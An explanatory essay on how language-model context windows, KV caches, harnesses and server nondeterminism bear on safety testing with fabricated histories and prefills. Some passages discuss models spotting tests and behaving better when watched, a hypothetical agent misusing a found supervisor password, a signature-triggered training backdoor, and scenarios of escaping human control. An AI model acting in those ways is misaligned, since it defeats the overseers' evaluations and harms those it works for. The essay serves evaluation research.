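# The context window as a frozen language model's entire state, and where that assumption breaks

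## What a language model computes, and what it keeps between calls

A large language model is a program that takes text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one, and so do coding agents, which open files, run commands and edit software for a user. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions fit the training material. The weights normally stop changing when training ends. A model whose weights no longer change is called frozen, and it carries nothing over from one request to the next. Its answer depends only on its weights, the text of the request and some randomness.

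Engineers sometimes say that the text is the model's entire state, where a state is the information a system has available at a given moment. This claim especially matters to people who test models for safety. If it is true, a tester can find out how a model would behave after a month of work for a company by writing the record that month would have left, giving it to the model and reading the reply. Much current testing relies on this shortcut, and whether it is sound depends on how models and the software around them run.

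### From a context to the next token

Before a model processes text, a small program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The context is the exact token sequence a model receives for one call (a request for output), including instructions and other material the user never sees. The context window is the longest sequence the model can take, and the input and output must fit in it together. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, likens the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from training data. The newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the others have one of 200,000.

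Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with numbers small enough to check by hand. Their context is three tokens that a customer-support agent might receive, "refund", "order" and "please". The vocabulary has four entries, each an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The model's layers convert every position in the context into a list of numbers. They use an operation called attention, which lets each position draw on all the positions before it, so the list at the last position reflects the whole context. In the example, that list is (1.0, 0.5).

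The weights also contain a list for every vocabulary entry, and the model scores an entry by comparing the two. For "look up the order" the learned list is (2.0, 1.0), so the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three actions score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (The technical name for these raw scores is logits.) A formula known as softmax then turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

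Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature setting. At $T = 1$, the four actions have probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

The calculation up to this point is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the same weights, tokens and numerical conditions give the same result every time. Randomness comes from the sampler, a separate piece of software that picks one token from the distribution. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a pseudo-random number in that range. Any number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation. A draw of 0.70 would escalate the case, although the lookup was about three times as likely, and another customer with an identical message might get the lookup. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the lookup's probability to 0.869, and raising it to 2 lowers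 the probability to 0.453. An operator can also have the sampler always take the most probable token, which is why Hydari and Iqbal think it imprecise to call such a model inherently random.

The sampler appends the chosen token to the context, the model computes a new distribution for the longer context, and the loop repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step, so a context fixes a probability for every reply the model could give. These probabilities form the model's behavior distribution in that context, and each reply is one sample from it. The distribution is too large to write out in full, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. Testers who want to know how often a model does something therefore have to sample many replies and count how many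 do it.

A simple implementation of the loop would repeat nearly all its work at each round. Attention computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. Each position can draw only on earlier positions, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the keys and values of the tokens before it. Servers therefore store them in a KV cache, which they can also reuse across calls if the new context begins with exactly the same tokens as an old one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that with this reuse the computation needed to run the model over a long conversation grows in proportion to its length rather than to the square of its length. At one time Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, and the resulting mismatch was enough to make the server recompute everything.

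The KV cache is the closest thing a language model has to internal memory, but it holds only what the model computed from tokens already in the context. Caching lowers the price of those tokens but does not free any space in the window. Sending the same tokens again would restore the cache exactly if the weights and arithmetic were the same, because the calculation is repeatable. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, calls the cache a derived "working state" and claims that resending the tokens would not restore it exactly. His claim is more plausible where two servers do the arithmetic slightly differently, or where the provider withholds some of the tokens from the person who would have to resend them.

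### A short chat, sent twice

A two-turn conversation in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Using the Messages API*, shows the consequence. The user greets Claude, and Claude answers "Hello!". The request is 12 tokens long and the reply 6. The user then asks for a description of large language models. This second request contains the greeting, the answer and the new question, 30 tokens in all, and the reply is 309 tokens long. A third request would start at roughly 340 tokens before the user had typed anything new.

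A language model therefore appears to remember a conversation because it rereads it. In the second turn, Claude can refer back to the greeting because the input includes it again. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for the company's own models, calling each request "independent and stateless". *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, by a developer who writes as crowecawcaw, concludes more generally that a language model is a pure function from text to text, and that the surrounding software creates the illusion of continuity in a chat.

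OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that a developer sends only the new message. This changes who stores the text, but the model still gets the earlier conversation as input on each call, though a cache may reduce the server's work. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input tokens. In Anthropic's version, which is in beta, a conversation can expire five minutes after the last request.

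The developer typed the assistant's "Hello!" in the second request of the two-turn example, and Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages do not have to come from Claude. Ronacher observes that, in the token sequence, the user's text and the assistant's text differ only in the special tokens and formatting that mark whose turn it is. This matters for testing because a developer can put any words in an assistant turn, and the model receives them in the same form as its own.

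### The model, the harness and the product

People often use one name, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for three different things. The model in the strict sense is the fixed function described above. The harness is the software around it, which builds the context for each call, runs the tools called in the model's output and returns the results. The product is what a customer uses, and its maker can add stored memories or new tools, or replace the model without changing the product's name.

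Bolin describes step by step how one harness, Codex, handles a request. When a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, Codex places general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the permissions in force and a note of the current folder before the user's message in the context. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints the README. If it requests a tool, Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the context and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls. The model never opens the file itself; it outputs a request for the file, and the contents are part of its input on the next call.

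It follows that the harness decides what the model has to go on. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts this in a compact notation. Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ the model's reply, and $s_t$ a checked summary of the conversation up to that point. The context $C_t$ can then take any of these forms, among others:

$$C_t = (u_1, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad C_t = (u_1, \dots, u_t), \qquad C_t = (s_{t-1}, u_t)$$

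The first is the full history, the second drops the model's own replies, and the third keeps only the summary and the new message. The user has had the same conversation in all three cases, but the model receives a different input in each. The full history includes the model's earlier mistakes without marking them as mistakes, as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* points out. In a coding session, it can also include an outdated copy of a file that someone has since changed, a problem that crowecawcaw raises. When a conversation approaches the limit of the window, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which is called compaction. Anthropic's chat interface can instead drop the oldest turns.

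Products add storage on top of the model. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of, for example, suicidal intent, which ChatGPT can use in a later, separate conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes from previous sessions on commands it used and mistakes to avoid. In an illustration by Anthropic, these notes take up 680 tokens of the context before the user types anything, and standing instructions take up another 4,200. If the agent "remembers" a project when the user returns a week later, that is because the harness loaded a file. The weights are the same unless the company has replaced the model, in which case the function itself is different.

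### Why testers write histories

Safety testing is difficult because the situations of most concern may arise only late in a run or conversation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on a model built to work alone in runs that can last hours, days or even weeks. Limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI concluded that evaluations should run as long as real use does. Conversations pose a similar problem, since some risks become visible only over many messages or several separate chats. But running weeks of use for every test is slow and expensive, testers need many samples from each situation, and the rare situation they want to test may never come up. They would much rather write the history themselves and start the test at its end.

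Such a text is a fabricated history, a context in which a tester wrote earlier turns, tool results or memories that did not arise in real use. The tester might write 200 steps of a software project in which the model has already found its supervisor's password, and then sample what comes next. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of test in which the tester supplies a record where the model appears to have begun a seriously harmful course of action, and observes whether it continues.

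A prefill is the part of such a text that appears in the model's own turn, as though the model had written it. Anthropic uses the word only for an unfinished assistant message at the end of the context. For example, a developer can add the opening "The answer is (" after a question about the Latin word for "ant" with three lettered options, and the model supplies only the letter, C. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject such requests, but developers can still write the assistant's earlier messages. Safety testers use the term more broadly. Wang and colleagues count three places for a prefill: the model's private reasoning, the first 25 words or so of an answer, and a complete earlier turn.

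A test can also use a real conversation in which a different model wrote the earlier replies. To check how Claude handles mental-health crises, Anthropic takes conversations that users had with older Claude models, some of which responded badly, and has a newer model continue from the middle. Anthropic says this makes the test harder because the newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Researchers have since begun to measure whether models do take such text for their own.

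All of these methods assume that a written reconstruction of a model's state can substitute for the state it reached in actual use. When OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it warned that the model might not repeat the same actions, partly because of randomness and partly because the environment was imperfectly reconstructed. Repeated sampling deals with the randomness, but the reconstruction is a harder problem. According to Hydari and Iqbal, an agent's state at any moment consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved material, the available tools, and an environment of files, databases and clocks. The harness turns some of this into tokens, and only those tokens reach the model. A tester therefore needs to know whether copying the token sequence is enough to reproduce the original behavior, or whether the things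 the harness built it from must be copied too.

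## Why the same context gives the same behavior, whoever wrote it

The case for testing with fabricated histories rests on a short piece of probability. Let $c$ be a context and let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ be a reply of $n$ tokens, the last of which marks the end of the reply. The probability of the reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the context and the reply's earlier tokens:

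$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the first token of a two-token reply has probability 0.6, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the reply has probability 0.3.

The right-hand side contains the weights, the tokens of $c$ and the tokens of the reply. It has no term for the date, for the person who typed $c$, or for whether the events in $c$ took place. Suppose a company's coding agent builds up a context over a month of work, and a tester types a copy that matches it token for token. The model computes the same function on the same inputs in both cases, so the first token of the reply has the same distribution. If the sampler appends the same token to both contexts, they still match, so the second token has the same distribution too, and so on to the end of the reply.

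Testers usually care about a type of reply, such as any reply in which the model copies out a password. The probability of the type is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that belong to it, so it is the same after the real context and after the copy. Total variation distance expresses this in one number. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, define it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event $A$:

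$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

A frozen language model has the same distribution of replies to a real context and to an exact copy of it, so someone who saw only the replies could only guess which context had produced them.

The argument holds only if the weights, token sequence, sampling settings and arithmetic are all the same. Real servers meet the last condition only approximately, because their rounding differs slightly between calls. The tokens must also be the model's only input, but some recurrent models can carry an internal state forward separately from the text.

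A sample program in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* contains an invented conversation history in which a user mentions a job in machine learning and later asks what job it was. Claude can answer even though the conversation never took place, because the answer is in the tokens.

### The cache adds nothing to the tokens

The KV cache that a server keeps during a conversation can be tens of thousands of times larger than the text, but it is computed from that text and the model's frozen weights, so it adds no information to them. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, calculate that a context of 10,000 tokens requires about 2.4 GiB of cache for Qwen3-32B and 4.8 GiB for Llama-3.1-405B. The tokens themselves, stored as four-byte numbers, take up 40 kilobytes.

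A model's behavior doesn't depend on who wrote its context, because the model calculates every key and value from the tokens and the weights. Server software relies on this fact. When a graphics processor's memory fills up, the server interrupts some replies partway through. As Shi and colleagues explain, it can copy an interrupted request's cache to ordinary memory, or discard the cache and rebuild it later from the saved tokens. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes how the serving system vLLM rebuilds the cache. It adds the tokens generated so far to the end of the user's original prompt and processes the whole as one new prompt. The model then continues its reply, and the calculation treats the part already written exactly like text that a user submitted.

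Many requests begin with the same tokens and can therefore share a cache. In one request log that *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) analyzes, servers processed 10.5 billion tokens, of which only 0.63 billion were unique. OpenAI does not share caches between organizations, but within one organization the text and settings determine whether a request can reuse a cache. If a tester at a company typed an exact copy of one of the company's recent conversations, the server might well continue from the numbers it cached during the original conversation.

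Anthropic promised in *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an earlier version of its documentation, that a response with caching would be identical to the one a developer would get without it. OpenAI says that caching does not change how the model generates tokens, but that two identical requests may still produce different outputs. OpenAI's description is better, because caching leaves the distribution unchanged and the sampler still draws from it at random.

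A model's internal numbers also almost surely determine the prompt that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last position. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at a position, and the last one determines the next token. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. The parts of a standard model are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Some weights separate the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing exactly on the curve, and the paper shows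 that training by gradient descent does not move them onto it.

They also looked for counterexamples and found no two prompts with the same final state in roughly five billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the last layer was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for counting as a match was 0.000001. An algorithm called SIPIT then recovered prompts from hidden states. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method on GPT-2 and recovered up to 97.5 percent of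 ten-token prompts exactly. They attribute most of the failures to near misses in the search, and the published SIPIT code reached 100 percent in their comparison.

Replay testing only requires that the tokens fix the internal numbers, so it does not depend on this result. But the result matters to a tester with an inexact copy of a history. If different prompts always give different hidden states, any edit affects the calculation, even a changed word hundreds of steps back. The effect may be far too small to alter what the model does, but the tester has to measure that. There are exceptions in theory. If two vocabulary entries had exactly the same learned numbers, swapping them would make no difference, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that someone would have to engineer such a case deliberately.

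### A chain whose states are strings

A Markov chain is a process whose future depends on its present state, not on how it reached that state. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, by Cleo Nardo, describes GPT models as Markov chains. The state is the string of tokens in the window, which Nardo calls a page-state. Each step adds a token at the end and, once the window is full, deletes one from the beginning. Zekri and colleagues later proved that this description fits any model that gives next-token probabilities from a limited window, whatever its internal structure.

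Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 14 states: two strings of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. From 01 the process can move only to 010 or 011. At 010 the window is full, so the leading 0 drops out and the process moves to 100 or 101. A 14-by-14 table holds the probability of every move, and most of its entries are zero.

Zekri and colleagues trained a small model on a sequence of 40 digits, then filled in this table by prompting it with the possible strings instead of waiting for it to reach each state on its own. For a model this small, supplied contexts are enough to map its entire behavior.

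For a real model, the table is far too large to fill in. Nardo estimates that GPT-3 (2020), which had a window of 2,048 tokens, has about $10^{9628}$ page-states. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that the practically relevant part of the table is much smaller. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each step, the window would still allow about $10^{2048}$ strings.

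Because the process keeps no record of tokens that leave the window, different histories can end in the same state. Nardo's example is a prompt of 2,048 zeros. The most likely next token is another zero, and after the oldest zero drops out, the string is the same as before. The model is no more likely to stop after 5,000 zeros, because its input doesn't include the count and has not changed since the window filled up, so the distribution over the next token has not changed either.

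To reproduce the model's behavior at the end of a month's work, a tester needs only the tokens in the context at that moment. If the harness has replaced three weeks of that work with a two-page summary, the tester needs the summary but not the original record.

Nardo also distinguishes "Static GPT", the model as a fixed function, from "Dynamic GPT", the process of sampling tokens and feeding them back in. Someone could know exactly what the function outputs for a given string and still have little idea how often the process reaches that string.

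### What an exact copy reproduces

An exact copy of a context reproduces the model's distribution of behavior, but each reply is still a random draw from that distribution. If a model misbehaves in 30 percent of its replies to some context, a tester who replays the context once has a 70 percent chance of getting a harmless reply, even if the original incident was serious. With ten replays, the chance that all of them are harmless falls to about 3 percent. Measuring the rate takes more replays. The observed rate will usually land between about 21 and 39 percent in 100 replies, and between about 27 and 33 percent in 1,000.

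One replay therefore cannot show that an incident report was wrong or that the model always acts as reported. To get the same reply on purpose, the tester would also need the random numbers the sampler drew the first time, which services rarely make available.

No part of the calculation stores whether the model wrote a turn, so the model can detect an inserted turn only from the turn's content, such as phrasing the model would rarely produce.

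A model can recognize a test and behave better in it than in real use only if the tester's text differs from what real use would have produced. If the copy is exact, anything in it that leads the model to treat the situation as a test is also in the real context, so the model will treat the real situation as a test too. This may be an odd way to behave in deployment, but the tester will have measured it correctly.

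### One run in a thousand

Suppose that a company uses a model to look after its computer systems. In one run out of every 1,000, the model comes across its supervisor's password in a file, and the context at that point is $c$. After $c$, the model uses the password without permission 30 percent of the time. The chance that any given run goes wrong in this way is

$$0.001 \times 0.3 = 0.0003,$$

or three in 10,000.

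A tester using only realistic runs would need about 3,300 on average to see one misuse of the password, and would still have a 74 percent chance of seeing none after 1,000. If the tester instead writes $c$ directly, no run has to reach the password by itself, and about 30 of 100 sampled replies will misuse it. The tester can also change one detail at a time, such as whose password it is, and sample again.

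However, those 100 replies don't show how often real runs reach $c$. If the model found the password in one run out of ten, three runs in 100 would go wrong. If it found the password in one run in a million, three runs in ten million would go wrong. The tester would measure 30 percent in both cases.

To calculate how often a run reaches $c$, one would have to multiply probabilities along the way. Let $x_t$ be what the world supplies at step $t$, such as a user's message or the contents of a file, and let $a_t$ be what the model writes in response. If $c$ contains $m$ such steps, the chance of arriving at it is

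$$P(c) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} q(x_t \mid \text{everything before}) \; p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{everything before}, x_t)$$

The factors $p_\theta$ come from the model, and a tester with access to its probabilities can compute them. The factors $q$ describe how users write and what companies leave in their files. The model's weights do not determine these factors, so the tester has to estimate them from real use.

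The formula also shows that the example is simplified. Any exact string of real length is extremely unlikely. Twenty tokens in a row with a probability of one half each already have a joint probability of less than one in a million, and a context with thousands of tokens will practically never occur twice. "One run in 1,000" must therefore describe a kind of situation, with a great many possible contexts $c$ in a set $S$. The rate that matters to the company is the average over that set, weighted by how often each context comes up:

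$$P(\text{misuse} \mid S) = \sum_{c \in S} P(c \mid S) \, p_\theta(\text{misuse} \mid c)$$

One fabricated context gives one term of this sum. If the tester put the password on the first line of a short file, but in real runs it is usually in the middle of a long one, the 30 percent could be well above the true average.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines its problem using both a model and a distribution over inputs. The problem is to estimate the probability that the model's output has some yes-or-no property when the input is drawn at random from that distribution. Sampling works when this probability is larger than about one divided by the number of samples. If it is much smaller, the samples will almost always include no output with the property, so sampling can't be used to tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

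Rare outputs matter because companies run their models so often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ and warns that large-scale use can turn such events into "eventual certainties". At ten million runs a day, the model in the example would misuse the password about 3,000 times. One of the paper's methods splits a tiny probability into a product of larger conditional ones, which are easier to estimate. The example's 0.001 × 0.3 is a product of this kind, and a fabricated context supplies only the second factor, 0.3.

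### Contexts that nobody can write

Researchers often claim that they can test a frozen model in any state "in principle". This is literally true, because the model assigns probabilities after every string that fits in its window, and anyone with access can submit any such string. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that this puts scientists in a far better position with AI systems than with people. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethical rules. If an AI system's inputs are mainly text, researchers can test it on an extremely broad array of prompts at computer speed, and if one produces something worrying, they can vary it to find out which features are responsible.

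Carlsmith also names inputs that nobody can produce today, such as the factorization of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows the primes, though a computer could instantly check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A model has some definite behavior after a string that contains the correct primes, but a tester has no way to find that string. If a model behaved well in every context except those that contain the correct primes, every test would find nothing wrong.

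Contexts like this have contents that are hard to make and easy to check. A digital signature is another case, since only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Someone could tamper with a model's training so that it misbehaved only when its context contained that person's valid signature. That person could then trigger the misbehavior at will, while a tester without the key could not. Carlsmith's examples also include a real cure for cancer. A tester can write that scientists have found one but can't describe the cure itself.

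The size of this obstacle depends on what the model can check on its own. If it runs a program to multiply the two primes, the tester can fabricate the program's output too and write that the product matches. The trick fails only if the model can do the multiplication itself or tell in some other way that the numbers are wrong. A weak model might accept a vague paragraph about a cancer drug that a model with expert knowledge of biology would treat as fiction. Fabrication therefore becomes harder as models become more capable.

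The gap also matters only if a model in real use can meet contexts that testers cannot write. As Carlsmith notes, an AI system needs to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on all conceivable ones. As long as nobody can factor RSA-2048, the correct primes will not turn up in deployment either. But a model may still be in use when someone makes a discovery that was out of reach during testing. An attacker may hold a key that the testers lack, or a research project may give a model supercomputer results that the testers could not afford to compute.

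Carlsmith is mainly concerned with situations where an AI system could really get out of human control. He thinks developers cannot test these directly, because a failed test could be the catastrophe itself. The factorization argument partly solves this problem. The model's next reply depends on the text in its context, which can be the same whether the opportunity is real or staged, so a tester can sample the reply without carrying out the actions in it. This makes testing a single step much less dangerous. It does not help if the opportunity involves things that only the real situation can supply, such as a bank's server accepting a login and returning the correct balance. Over many steps, the tester has to keep inventing the world's responses, and any of them may be wrong. Carlsmith adds that a system that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous for people to interact with at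 all, in which case even its written replies would be a risk.

### Contexts that nobody has thought of

Most contexts that could make a model misbehave contain nothing unforgeable, so a competent tester could type them, but nobody knows which ones they are. Researchers call the search for them the problem of eliciting bad contexts. The tester starts with full access to a model and a context A in which it behaves well, and tries to find a related context B in which it would plant a flaw in a program or lie to its user. B might be a slightly different set of instructions or a file with an unusual comment.

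Once someone has found B, they can easily confirm it by running the model and reading the replies. Finding B is difficult because there are so many possible strings, and a harmless reply to one gives little indication of which to try next. Researchers have proposed guiding the search with the model's internals, for example by identifying a pattern of activity that goes with harmful output and then looking for text that produces the pattern.

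With enough optimization, an attacker running such a search can often find a string, sometimes just meaningless characters, that makes a model output almost anything. The model really does misbehave after that string, but that is little evidence of what it would do for an ordinary customer. A useful search has to find contexts that both cause misbehavior and are reasonably likely to come up. This requires both quantities from the password example, and the weights alone provide only one of them.

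A company can do some of the searching by saving the contexts its model receives in real use, which it can then replay as often as it likes. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 runs, a log of 1,000 runs has a 63 percent chance of containing it, and a log of 5,000 runs has a more than 99 percent chance. If the situation comes up once in a million runs, the log of 5,000 has only about a 0.5 percent chance of containing it. Logs also record a situation only after the model has been in it, which is too late if the first failure would do serious harm.

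## Why identical text can still give different probabilities on real servers

The argument for exact replay assumes that the same weights and tokens always produce the same numbers, but on commercial servers the numbers often differ slightly between requests. These differences begin with how computers add numbers, and they occur even at a temperature of zero, when the sampler always takes the most probable token and no randomness should remain.

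Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, a computer that keeps three digits can get different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4 depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test with eight numbers that sum to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different totals.

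### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the routines that compute a language model's reply on a graphics processor (GPU) combine additions in an order fixed in advance. When the company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. It therefore rejects the common explanation that replies vary because a GPU does thousands of additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish.

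The order of addition changes because servers process requests in batches. A GPU works more efficiently on many requests at once, so the server combines whichever ones are waiting. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one row among several cores and then add their subtotals. The same set of requests would give the same numbers every time, but no customer controls how many other people are using the server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences spread through the model's layers and into later tokens, and sometimes change the text.

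Replaying a history can change the grouping too. In a real conversation the server reads the text turn by turn and builds on its KV cache, whereas a tester sends the finished history in one piece. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the software does its additions in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, software that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, while the same 128 tokens in one piece fill four. So Ronacher is right that resending the tokens would not restore the cache exactly with such software, although the difference is only in the rounding.

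### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this affects replies by giving Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After that, the contexts were no longer all the same, so the replies could diverge further.

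The company then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that group additions the same way for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence that batching caused the variation, because the model, prompt and sampling settings stayed the same.

The fix makes the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, and the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. Better attention code reduced that to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar change to SGLang, a widely used server program, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. Over 50 trials of one test, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs, while the modified version produced one. LMSYS recommends the slower mode mainly for debugging and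 reproducible research.

Sampling at temperature zero makes the problem look worse than it is for most safety tests. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499. At temperature zero, a rounding difference that swaps them makes the sampler always choose the second token instead of the first. At temperature 1, the same difference would change each token's chance by about 0.2 percentage points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tasks at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs.

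### Which probabilities move

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities instead of the text. They ran four open models on three Nvidia processors and one Huawei processor. They put a test question in a batch with 1 to 15 other questions and repeated every set-up 50 times. At each step they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. They stopped the comparison when any run chose a different token, so that all the runs had the same preceding text.

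For about 90 percent of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities in the 50 runs were less than 0.01 percentage points apart. For about 1 percent, the gap reached 5 points. The first figure overstates how stable the probabilities are, because most of the top ten tokens have almost no chance of being chosen, and probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more.

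The softmax formula explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that rounding shifts the raw scores by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but a shift changes the probability more when another token has a similar score. If two tokens have equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 changes its probability from 0.5 to about 0.525. If a token already has a probability of 0.999, the same shift adds about 0.0001. Rounding therefore mainly affects the points in a reply where two or more tokens are about equally likely. In a safety test, the choice between refusing and complying may be one of these points.

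The study covered models small enough to run on one processor. Commercial models usually run on many at once, which could add further variation.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) isolated the effect of batching in a very small model. They ran each text alone, alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32. The control produced no changes. The batch changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 4.3 percent of steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart.

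The shifts were eight times as large in bfloat16, a common number format that keeps few significant digits, as in the more precise float16. In float32, which needs twice the memory, no top token changed. Text length had a less predictable effect. In bfloat16, more than half the steps had a shift at 256 tokens, but none did at 512 tokens at any batch size tested. Someone who tested only the longer text would conclude that batching made no difference.

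Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical variation changed by only 3 percent between batches of 2 and 64. The results may not be directly comparable, because Fu and colleagues measured the spread over 50 runs and the other study compared single pairs of runs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use only part of their network for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, a router scores alternative blocks of the network, called experts, and activates the top few. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can decide which one runs, so the same text can be processed with different weights.

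*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. The researchers had a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights answer 2,048 mathematics problems using SGLang, then passed the finished text through Megatron, a program for training models, with the same weights. About 10 percent of the router's choices were different, and 94 percent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in an ordinary model. When the researchers made Megatron reuse the router's choices from SGLang, the mismatch fell to nearly the level of the ordinary model. *Relax* (2026) applies the same method in two other training systems and reports a smaller reduction of about 38 percent.

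Ma and colleagues compared two different programs, so their result probably overstates the difference between two calls to one server. But a tester who replays a company's logs in research software is also using a different program from the one that produced them. Saving the router's choices along with the tokens would bring the replay closer to the original run.

Some mixture-of-experts systems also limit how many tokens each expert can take from one batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) explains that which experts process a customer's token can then depend on what other customers sent at the same time.

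### Copies, substitutes and bugs

Rounding differences occur even when a provider runs the model it promises. Larger differences arise when the provider runs a different version under the same name. Companies often quantize models, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and a quantized copy is a slightly different function. Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to detect this, in which the provider and a checker use the same random numbers and the checker recomputes each token. When both ran the model properly, over 98 percent of the tokens matched. When the provider's copy had its weights reduced to four bits each, the method detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

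A detectable difference sometimes affects things a tester cares about, though not always. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2, of versions of the model served by other firms. Some were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in their use of tools.

A provider may also route a request to a cheaper model. Fu and colleagues point to research on detecting such substitutions by comparing repeated outputs. If the provider substitutes a model or deliberately updates the weights, replaying the text on the original model is not guaranteed to give the same probabilities.

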